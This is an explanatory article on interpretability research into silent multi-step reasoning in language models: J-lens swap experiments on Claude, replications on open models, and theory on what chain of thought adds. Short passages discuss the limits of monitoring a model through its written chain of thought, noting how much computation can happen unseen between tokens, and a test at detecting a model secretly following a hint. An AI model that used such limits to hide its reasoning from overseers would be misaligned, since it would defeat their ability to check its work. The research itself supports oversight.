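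When the researchers cut off everything that the modules received from the workspace, the models still got 2,017 of 2,048 answers right. Replacing the broadcast with one from another question changed no answers. The module with access to every record had found the person, kept the result in its own internal state and then looked up the place, so the intermediate result never had to pass through the workspace. The output stage did make some use of the workspace as a store, and blocking that connection led to 405 fewer correct answers.

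So a system does not necessarily chain its steps through a limited channel just because the channel broadcasts to every module or because the system answers a two-step question correctly. Similarly, the brain recordings described earlier show when information about a task reaches frontal and parietal areas, but not whether the areas that receive it use it to compute something new.

Ablation can also mislead in the other direction, by making a workspace that a model uses look almost unnecessary. In one experiment, He and Wu gave the two memory-reading modules a second connection and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples. Two models trained this way later lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the researchers set the workspace to zero. Yet a transplanted message still produced 76 and 134 new recombined answers, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The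 models therefore used the workspace when it was available, although they could largely manage without it. They lost 96 and 84 answers when the researchers replaced its content with that of an unrelated input, so a channel's apparent importance depends on how an experimenter disables it.

### From small models to a pretrained one

AFGW has 6.9 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while large language models have billions. Its world consists of a few invented facts in fixed sentence patterns. The four main models kept their accuracy in worlds with twice as many people, objects and places, answering 973 of 1,024 two-step questions without further training, but these questions still needed only one transfer between modules. AFGW has only four rounds for each token, so it can't repeat the cycle for as long as a task requires. The type of question also determines in advance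 which module will answer. The counting network ran longer chains but could not use an intermediate result to decide what to do next. Neither network has been shown to carry out a branching instruction of several steps.

AFGW is also weak evidence for workspace theory's account of competition. When He and Wu replaced the learned weights with fixed, equal ones, the models were about as accurate and still recombined. According to the theory, one content enters the brain's workspace and excludes the others, whereas AFGW broadcasts a mixture. He and Wu leave capacity limits and all-or-none entry to future tests.

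The researchers also tried two of their tests, the transplant and the control of lookups, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model first wrote a name to answer a question about who owned something. It then received a table of names and locker codes and had to give the code for the person it had just named. At an early layer, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of that name with one from another input.

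The transplant raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. In a transformer, attention performs the lookup, so the researchers restored or copied the later layers' attention weights on the table. Both manipulations worked in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant had changed, while random changes of the same size worked in 2. The model seems to use the name to find the right row of the table, much as AFGW uses its broadcast to find the right person.

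The result is less clear-cut than in AFGW, because 57 of the 128 answers were not the recombined one. The model also had other ways to reach the answer. When the researchers removed the information that attention could take from the name, it still got 69 of 128 answers right, down from 100. They also knew which token to alter, because they had chosen a task in which the model writes down its intermediate result. If a model takes both steps without writing that result down, or develops workspace-like activity that nobody designed, researchers first have to find the intermediate result and the part of the model that uses it.

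## Silent steps within a single pass

Completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" takes two steps. The reader has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires finding an unstated item and then a fact about that item. If a language model gives the answer as its next token, it has not written "spider" anywhere, so any chaining must have taken place between its layers.

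The question has the same form as "add two, then compare with five", with two operations and one intermediate result. As a test, it also has the same weakness as that task. A model whose training text often mentions webs, spiders and eight legs together could produce "8" without first identifying the animal.

### Finding the unstated item in time

Information in a single pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the second step can use only knowledge stored above the layer where the first step finishes. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and only layers 20 to 25 can look up state capitals (the numbers are invented). If the model identifies "Texas" at layer 15, those layers can retrieve "Austin". If it doesn't identify "Texas" until layer 28, no later layer can look up the capital.

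Early studies found both patterns. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues, describes 2024 work by Biran and colleagues, who found that early layers identified the unstated item and later layers used it. Many wrong answers came from identifying the item too late. Biran and colleagues confirmed this by "back-patching", or copying activity from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the layers above. This gave the model a second chance to use the item and could correct wrong answers.

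Models also failed after finding the unstated item. In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the item but often did not use it in the second step. Yu and colleagues found errors in which the item was so prominent in the higher layers that it outweighed the answer, as "Texas" might outweigh "Austin". They improved accuracy substantially by letting lower layers reuse what higher layers had computed at other positions, a kind of feedback that an ordinary pass lacks.

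Models answered some two-step questions correctly without chaining the steps. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that models formed an internal representation of the unstated middle item when they took both steps, but bypassed it when the first item and the answer had a familiar link. Performance fell to roughly a third on questions without such shortcuts.

A model can answer the same question both through an intermediate step and directly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Patterns of activity that represented Texas combined with patterns for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas patterns with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped the state.

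Networks seem to learn this kind of chaining abruptly. According to Pan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on symbolic reasoning problems and found that the networks first memorized their examples. Much later, a circuit that generalized to new combinations replaced the memorizing one. This happened sooner when more of the training examples required combining facts. The amount of data a network needs to learn a chain grows exponentially with the number of steps.

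These studies showed that a transformer can pass an intermediate result from lower to higher layers. They did not establish whether different intermediate results share a format that many parts of the model can use, as they would in a global workspace.

### Reading the words a model could write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared format in Anthropic's Claude models. Psychologists rely mainly on verbal report to tell whether a person is aware of something, so the researchers searched for internal contents that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so.

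Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model goes on to write. For each layer L, it computes a matrix:

J(L) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(L, t)

Here h(L, t) is the residual stream vector at layer L and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the vector at the last layer and position t′, which is the same as t or later. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much a tiny change in each entry of the first vector changes each entry of the second. The average covers pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.

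The averaging is necessary because the same content has different effects in different contexts. While a model is working out how many legs a spider has, a little more "spider" in the residual stream would make it more likely to write "8". Over a thousand unrelated passages, these context-specific effects should mostly cancel out and leave a general tendency to write "spider".

To read a layer, the researchers compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

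scores = softmax(W × norm(J(L) × h(L, t)))

J(L) translates the vector into the format of the last layer, and norm rescales it. W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn a final vector into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are the words the model is disposed to write, now or later.

This gives every token its own direction in the residual stream, called its J-lens vector. The J-space contains every sum of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. J-space content shares the residual stream with a lot of other information and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation there.

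Two older tools are less suited to finding intermediate steps. The logit lens applies W directly to a middle layer, as if every layer used the same format as the last one, and its readings of earlier layers are mostly noise. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the steps before it. For a question with the unstated intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward.

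The layer numbers here follow Gurnee and colleagues, who number layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of the model's depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the unspoken steps appear between about layer 38 and about layer 92. Readings from earlier layers make little sense, and those from later layers mostly show the next token.

### Replacing "spider" with "ant"

In the question about webs, the J-lens finds "spider" at the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swap it for "ant". They work out how much of each word's J-lens vector the residual stream contains, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else as it was:

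new h = h + (a − s) × v(spider) + (s − a) × v(ant)

Here s and a are the amounts of "spider" and "ant", and v is each word's J-lens vector. If s is 5 and a is 1, the swap removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". The researchers do this at every token position and let the pass continue. The model's answer changes from 8 to 6.

They repeated the experiment on 50 two-hop questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

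A swap can also change a plan. When Claude wrote a second line to rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" before Claude began the line, which ended in "the coming fight". After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The planned rhyme therefore influenced the word before it.

In another case, the intermediate result was a decision. The model read a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the two versions reversed both answers.

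A swap could succeed even if the later layers computed nothing. If the vector for "ant" already contained some "6", they would only have to relay it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. If the "ant" vector worked that way, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap of the unstated item took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, before the model had computed the answer.

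The vector's origin is another reason to doubt that the later layers only relay an answer. In He and Wu's experiments, the transplanted message came from a run on a different input, where the sender could already have computed the answer. The "ant" vector, by contrast, comes from an average over general text, very little of which can have been about ants' legs. The later layers presumably supply the number of legs themselves, which would make this recombination.

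The model also represents "spider" outside the J-space, and in much more detail. To find out which part matters, the researchers built a second representation of each unstated item without using the J-lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied the same item in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all items. Only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance in the result lay in the J-space. They split it into two parts and swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts:

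| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors, as before | 60% |
| J-space part of the new representation | 61% |
| everything outside the J-space | 28% |
| everything outside the J-space, with the item's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28 percent. Swapping the larger part worked mainly because later layers used it to write the new item into the J-space, and the swap almost stopped working when the researchers prevented that. The model therefore has much more information about the spider than it uses for the second step, which depends mainly on the small part in the J-space.

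### From 21 to 42 to 49

A two-hop question has one intermediate result. Gurnee and colleagues also followed a chain with two intermediate results, by giving Opus 4.5 the problem ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7. The model has to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, and add 7. It correctly answered 49 without writing any steps.

None of the three numbers appeared in the J-space in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rose in the ranking together until about layer 71. They reached first place in the order the calculation requires: 21 at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

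The order alone doesn't prove that the model computed 42 from 21. The researchers got better evidence of a chain from a separate experiment, in which they intervened on the model's activity. They found that each value affected the computation at the same depths where the J-lens had detected it.

The timing is approximate because the researchers sampled only 25 layers, about four units apart, so a gap of eight is only two measurements wide. It is also unclear why the three numbers rise together at first. The model may be narrowing down all three values at once, or numbers in general may become more active when it reads a sum.

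Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Lin and colleagues in which models doing silent arithmetic often treated operations as if their order made no difference. The models did well on problems with a fixed layout, but their performance collapsed when the statements came in random order. A correct answer to one familiar kind of sum is therefore weak evidence that a model follows a general procedure.

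Claude can also do a short calculation while writing about something else. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "nine" at one of the copied tokens and "seven" at later layers, though neither number appeared in the text.

### One country, several questions

In a workspace, several processors should be able to use the same content. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test of this. Researchers asked Claude several questions about France and made the same swap, from "France" to "China", in each. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap should have changed at most one of these answers.

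This is also an argument against relay. If the later layers were passing on ready-made answers, the vector for "China" would have to contain all four answers, and the question would have to determine which one they passed on. A simpler explanation is that the vector identifies the country and later layers look up the fact.

The wider experiment had mixed results. Gurnee and colleagues used four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four questions for each category. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent), and doubling its strength raised the count to 101. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials on countries and in none of the 48 on number words. The other 34 successes came from the 96 trials on months and animals, and more of them were on months.

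Swaps usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The swap formula helps explain this. If the residual stream contains little of either word's vector, s and a are both close to zero, and exchanging them changes almost nothing. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model answered without an intermediate result, because the model may have used one that the J-lens vector doesn't capture well.

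For example, the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it in directions that don't match the vectors for words like "three". The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The model's connections also favor J-space content. At the middle layers, feedforward layers respond about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction of the same length. Attention layers are made up of units called heads, which each move information in their own way, and some heads specialize in carrying J-space content to later positions. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a word into the J-space while Claude read a question, then asked which thought they had implanted. Claude named the word in 54 percent of trials, but in only 9 percent after they disabled the 1 percent of heads that carried J-space content best. Disabling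 randomly chosen heads did not cause this drop.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

According to workspace theory, familiar operations can run without the workspace because the brain already has direct connections for them. A language model is trained far more on continuing text than on anything else. So if the J-space works like a workspace, changing its content should affect the model's answers to unusual questions about a text more than its continuation of that text.

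Gurnee and colleagues tested this with short passages whose language was obvious but never named. In one of them, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question:

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
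| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | yes | yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence, and the model still detected it after the swap. The results followed this pattern for all eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, including those that the swap did not affect. So finding a word with the J-lens doesn't by itself show that the model is using it.

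In a second experiment, Claude continued a text that breaks its lines at a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

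They then asked for the first letter of that number. This requires two chained steps, from the count to its name and from the name to a letter. Numbers appeared at even more positions than before, although the answer contained none. The swap changed the answer from F to S, as expected if the count had become sixty-something. The results were similar across eleven passages, and they also show that swaps can work on numbers, at least when the model has to report a count or use it in a further step.

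The model can also need a concept in order to avoid saying it. In a test with 63 items, each sentence implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. After the researchers removed the concept's J-lens vector from the earlier middle layers, Claude could still name the country when asked. But when asked to name a country the sentence did not describe, it wrongly gave the implied one about five times as often as before. Claude seems able to name the country using other information, but it needs the J-space to rule the country out.

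To measure how much Claude relies on the J-space in general, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to write, since removing those would obviously change the output. Without this ablation, Sonnet 4.5 answered almost all the two-hop questions correctly. When the ablation covered the widest range of layers, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. It could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before.

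The ablation also reduced performance on translation, summarizing, trivia questions and sonnet writing to well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, even though a trivia question often needs only one step. Because the ablation removes ten contents at once, a wrong answer to a two-hop question could come from losing the topic or the question itself instead of the unstated item. The ablation is good evidence that silent chaining needs the J-space. The swaps are better evidence of what the J-space contributes, because replacing one item lets researchers predict which new answer should follow.

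### Results from other models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because Anthropic does not release its models' parameters, but they can try the method on open models. Anthropic shared a draft with several reviewers and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages of text.

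Some of the findings carried over to Qwen. The J-lens recovered unspoken English words when Qwen worked in other languages, and swapping those words changed the output. Swaps also had a weak effect on what Qwen reported thinking of. But the experiments on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain these failures.

Qwen's two-hop results matter most for the question of chaining, and they differed from Claude's. Swapping the unstated item did change Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. This fits an explanation without a chain. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could activate a general idea of Frenchness and, in parallel, the idea of a capital city. Together, these might produce "Paris" without the model identifying France. Swapping "France" for "China"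 would still change the answer, because it would replace the Frenchness.

Nanda considers this unlikely for Claude, because swapping the unstated item works there at layers where swapping the answer is less effective. For Qwen, he suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs as closely related as France and Paris. Harder questions could test this. For now, the evidence that J-space content links two separate lookups comes mainly from Claude. Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate results in a common internal space, and he considers the J-lens a useful but rough way to read it.

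*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports a clearer failure. The J-lens predicted the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. Refitting the lens on more text did not help.

This result provides little evidence about chaining, because the GPT-2 post involved no two-hop questions or swaps. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, and they argue that a tool for finding intermediate steps should not be optimized for that. But the post also tested predictions of the next five tokens, which is closer to what the J-lens is for, and the J-lens did worse there too. The method may not work on models this small, or GPT-2 may be a poor test because the logit lens works unusually well on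 it.

A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of Nanda's review, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, tried the J-lens on a more practical task, detecting when a version of Qwen2.5-7B was secretly following a hint. The J-lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies. This advantage was smaller than the reader had required in advance. Being able to recover an unspoken word therefore does not yet mean being able to reliably detect what a model is doing.

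### What the lens misses, and where the layers run out

The J-lens has vectors only for single-token concepts. "Photosynthesis" is several tokens in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens can detect only its first fragment, "phot". This limitation probably explains some of the failed swaps.

Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens, a variant for longer words. They had Claude write passages that each stopped just before a given word, then averaged the model's activity at the stopping point. On two-hop questions, the original lens did much worse as the unstated item grew longer, while the variant did about equally well at every length. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", and swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed this to "German". Like the tuned lens, the variant sometimes skips to the answer too early.

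Both lenses produce a list of words without the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether the model was working out how many legs a spider has or had just read the answer. Many chains depend on such relations. In 9 − 3, for example, the order of the numbers matters.

The experiments show what later layers do with content once it is in the J-space, but not what puts it there. The line-length experiment suggests some form of selection, since the same count enters the J-space for one task but not for another. Researchers have not found the mechanism, and they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space beyond the rough rule that unfamiliar combinations do and routine ones don't.

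Even a perfect lens would find only short chains within a pass, because the number of layers is fixed. In the arithmetic example, 21 came first at layer 71 and 42 eight layers later. At that pace, the remaining layers would fit only three operations after the 21. A model might fit in more by starting earlier or working on several parts at once, but it can't add layers for a harder problem.

Both theory and experiments support this limit. Pan and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a standard transformer of fixed depth cannot solve inherently serial problems that require more computation as the input grows. They also cite studies in which models with too few layers failed at multi-step tasks because the chain stopped partway.

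## Writing steps down and reading them back

Claude can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, but it would run out of layers on a long enough calculation. A model can avoid this limit by writing out the steps, as in "4 + 17 = 21, 21 * 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49", because each result it writes becomes input to its later passes.

### One token at a time

Suppose that every number and symbol in that line is a single token. The line then has 17 tokens, and the model runs 17 forward passes to write it. Only three of the tokens are new results. The model spends the other passes copying numbers, choosing operations and adding punctuation, as in this stretch from the middle:

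| Last token so far | What the pass has to work out | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| = | the sum of 4 and 17 | 21 |
| 21 | that the first calculation is finished | , |
| , | which number the next calculation starts from | 21 |
| 21 | which operation the question asks for next | * |
| * | which number to multiply by | 2 |
| 2 | that the calculation is complete except for its result | = |
| = | 21 times 2 | 42 |

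In the last row, attention layers bring the 21, the multiplication sign and the 2 to the "=" position, and feedforward layers turn them into a representation of 42. Once the model has written "42", that number is available from the first layer at the new position. Two calculations' worth of work is now behind the model, which only has to fetch the 42 and add 7. (A real model may start multiplying one token earlier, since it has everything it needs once it has written the 2.)

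Some attention heads seem to specialize in fetching earlier results. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Cabannes and colleagues that found "iteration heads", which attend to tokens the model has already generated and carry interim results forward. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5". In He and Wu's test, Qwen also used an earlier result when it looked up the locker code for a name it had just written.

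At each step, a model normally computes only the new position instead of processing the whole text again. The software stores the keys and values that attention needs from earlier positions and reuses them. This works because the vectors at those positions don't change when the text gets longer.

### Why a late result has to become a token

The model could leave the 21 in its internal vectors without writing it down, but later positions could then look it up only in layers above the one where it formed.

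A model with 100 layers might arrive at 21 in layer 71 and need eight layers for each further operation. At the next position, layers 72 and up can read the 21, but layers 1 to 71 can't, because attention in each layer uses only what earlier positions held when they entered that same layer. The 42 therefore appears at layer 79 at the earliest, and the 49 at layer 87. Both would have appeared at the same layers in the original position, so moving to a new one doesn't help.

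If we draw the positions from left to right and the layers from bottom to top, information inside the model can move right or up but never down. However long the text is, any route through this grid that doesn't go through written text passes through each layer at most once. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that chain of thought is the only way for a transformer to get information from later layers back to earlier ones. When the model writes "21", the number goes from the top of the grid back to the bottom, so all 100 layers can use it.

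A model that writes its steps can still do some of its chaining internally. When a result forms in a low layer, higher layers at later positions can read the vector that holds it, so the model doesn't have to write it down. The text may therefore contain only some of the intermediate results the model used.

Each step can return very little information to the model's bottom layer. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because much of the vector's capacity may hold nothing the next step needs. One token is enough for a small number such as 21, but an arbitrary 16-digit number takes about 53 bits, so the model would need at least four tokens to write it.

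A written token also doesn't record how confident the model was. Suppose the model gives "21" a probability of 90 percent and "22" 10 percent. If the software picks "21", the lowest layers receive the same token they would have received if the model had been certain. Dehaene and Sigman proposed something similar for people, with each decision passing on only its winning result. In a transformer, however, higher layers at later positions can still read the vector from the earlier position, which may contain traces of "22".

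*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests treating the writing and rereading of tokens as one of the ways a model computes with its workspace. On this view, the workspace can run for any number of steps, but its content must pass through the narrow channel of a single token at regular intervals.

### Written steps protect against damage to the J-space

If written text can hold intermediate results, a model that writes its steps should rely less on its internal workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Their J-space ablation reduced the model's scores much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They conclude that the model wrote down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

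The ablation method may account for part of the difference, because it spared the vectors for words the model was about to write. When the model is about to write "42", the ablation leaves the vector for 42 in place. When the model answers directly, 42 is an unspoken step on the way to 49, so the ablation can remove it. The comparison is good evidence that writing makes the model less vulnerable to this kind of damage, but weaker evidence that the model stops using the J-space to produce each written result.

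### What writing adds in theory

Researchers can use complexity theory to measure how much a model gains from writing steps down. They keep the number of layers fixed, let the input length n grow, and ask which problems the model can solve with some setting of its parameters.

In a version of the shell game, five different cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out their final order from a list of n moves that each rearrange them. Someone who follows the moves one at a time has to remember only the current order, which is one of 120. A machine that works this way, with a fixed number of states and a rule for updating its state after each input symbol (here, a move), is called a finite automaton.

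Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, combined earlier results with new proofs to give these limits:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most the problems that a Turing machine solves with about log n squares of working memory |
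| about n | everything that a finite automaton or a Turing machine solves in about n steps |
| any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes, each over as many inputs as needed. Fixed depth lets these circuits do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. Most complexity theorists believe that the shell game lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, a transformer of fixed depth can solve it at every length only by writing out intermediate steps, and about n tokens are enough.

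The proof that writing down steps is enough to solve the shell game works like the sum at the start of this section. After reading the list, the model writes a token for the starting order of the cups. On each later pass, the token it has just written gives the current order. Attention fetches the next move from the list, feedforward layers look up the resulting order, and the model writes that order as the next token. After n moves, one more token gives the answer. Because each pass handles at most one move, the model needs no extra layers for a longer list.

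The hard part of the proof is making attention fetch the right move. On its tenth written step, the model has to find the tenth move. Attention computes averages, so a count tends to come out as a fraction whose denominator depends on the position, and the same number looks different in different places. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a formula that turns a pair of numbers (x, y) into a vector of length 1:

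φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / length of (x, y, −x, −y)

Dividing x and y by the same positive number does not change φ(x, y), so φ(10/i, 1/i) is the same vector at every position i. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only when they encode the same number, so attention can match step 10 with move 10.

A similar method can imitate a Turing machine. The model can't erase anything it has written, so it keeps a log of changes instead of a tape. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. Attention adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, and looks up the latest entry for a square to find what it contains. If the log records a 1 written on square 3 at step 5 and a 0 written there at step 9, the square now contains 0. Imitating t steps of the machine takes t tokens, plus whatever the model needs to print the answer.

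Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a few tokens can add only a little. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing only the written tokens and recalculating everything else as needed. With log n tokens, this takes only about log n cells of memory, so the transformer can't solve any problem that requires more. A separate argument limits what the transformer can do with n tokens. The simulation takes about 2n passes, each over at most 2n positions, so the total work grows roughly as n².

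Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, used a stricter hardware model, in which numbers have a fixed number of bits however long the input is. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can then solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. For an input of length n, writing about log n tokens still does not let it solve problems outside that class. With T tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute, provided its vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. Each token can record the output of one gate, which later passes can read to compute other gates.

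These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't show that a particular model will fail on a particular problem. In the shell game, a model could combine moves 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, do the same for moves 3 and 4, then combine those results, and so on. This takes only ten rounds for 1,024 moves, so a deep model that learned this method could follow a very long shell game silently.

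For other problems, nobody knows such a shortcut. One example is squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by another number. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task, on combining rearrangements and on working out the output of a circuit. The transformers needed only a few layers when they wrote out the steps, but many layers when they didn't, and in some cases they could not solve the tasks at all without written steps. On a fourth task, addition with remainders, even shallow transformers could work in parallel.

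These experimental results also depend on training, which the theorems don't cover. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that a model would learn them from examples. Their constructions also use an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified transformer.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable budget of at least n tokens, there are problems a transformer can't solve within that budget but can solve with slightly more tokens. For example, some problems need more than n tokens but no more than n^1.01.

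To prove it, Le and colleagues started from the coarser result that raising the budget from t to t⁹ must help a transformer, because transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other and Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. They then supposed that some smaller increase never helps. By padding inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes a given budget smaller relative to the input, they showed that the next increase would not help either, nor the one after that. Repeating the argument eventually takes the budget past t⁹, which contradicts the coarser result.

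In these theorems, written tokens are a computing resource, much like time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of tokens.

The benefits seen in practice fit this picture fairly well. Pan and colleagues cite a comparison by Sprague and colleagues across 20 benchmarks, in which asking models to write their steps helped mainly with math and symbolic logic. It helped much less on other tasks and sometimes hurt performance. Answering a question that requires knowing a fact takes few sequential steps, so extra passes help less.

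### How much can happen between two tokens

The theorems don't establish how much a real model can compute without writing out steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an upper limit using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform between two points that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, those points are tokens, so the measure covers a single pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and define its depth as the length of the longest sequence in which each operation has to wait for the one before. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 9. The official definition uses the shallowest circuit that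 computes the same function, but excludes circuits so large that they amount to lookup tables. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so they calculate upper bounds on the depth from the network's actual design.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text, they found these bounds:

| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
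| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

The numbers count arithmetic operations and don't directly measure steps of reasoning. A single step such as doubling 21 may take hundreds of operations or more, and a shallower circuit might do the same work. The formulas are more informative. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the bound for the largest model, because attention can combine the extra positions in parallel, but writing another token adds a whole pass. If the 27B model writes 100 tokens, the full computation can be more than a million operations deep, with at most 11,662 of them between one token and the next.

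This matters for people who want to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. If a task needs more serial computation than fits into one pass, some of that computation has to go through the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that tokens are readable, which doesn't establish that the words reflect the computation behind them. The measure also can't guarantee that a difficult task produces a visible trace, since even the smallest model's bound allows a good deal of computation that never appears in the text.

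### Learning to check and change course

The loop described so far is the same in any transformer that generates text. A reasoning model differs in what it has learned to write. During reinforcement learning, it typically attempts a problem many times and is rewarded for attempts that reach the correct answer, which makes the tokens in those attempts more likely in future. The model keeps writing habits that tend to lead to correct answers, including ones that nobody demonstrated.

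In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero in this way, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. During training, its chains of thought became longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened these behaviors more than it created them, because the starting model had already learned from human writing, which contains many corrections and second attempts.

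Checking is valuable because errors build up along a chain. If each step is correct 99 percent of the time, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct only about 37 percent of the time. If the model also catches nine out of ten errors and redoes those steps, the figure rises to about 90 percent. (These percentages are only an illustration and assume that errors are independent.)

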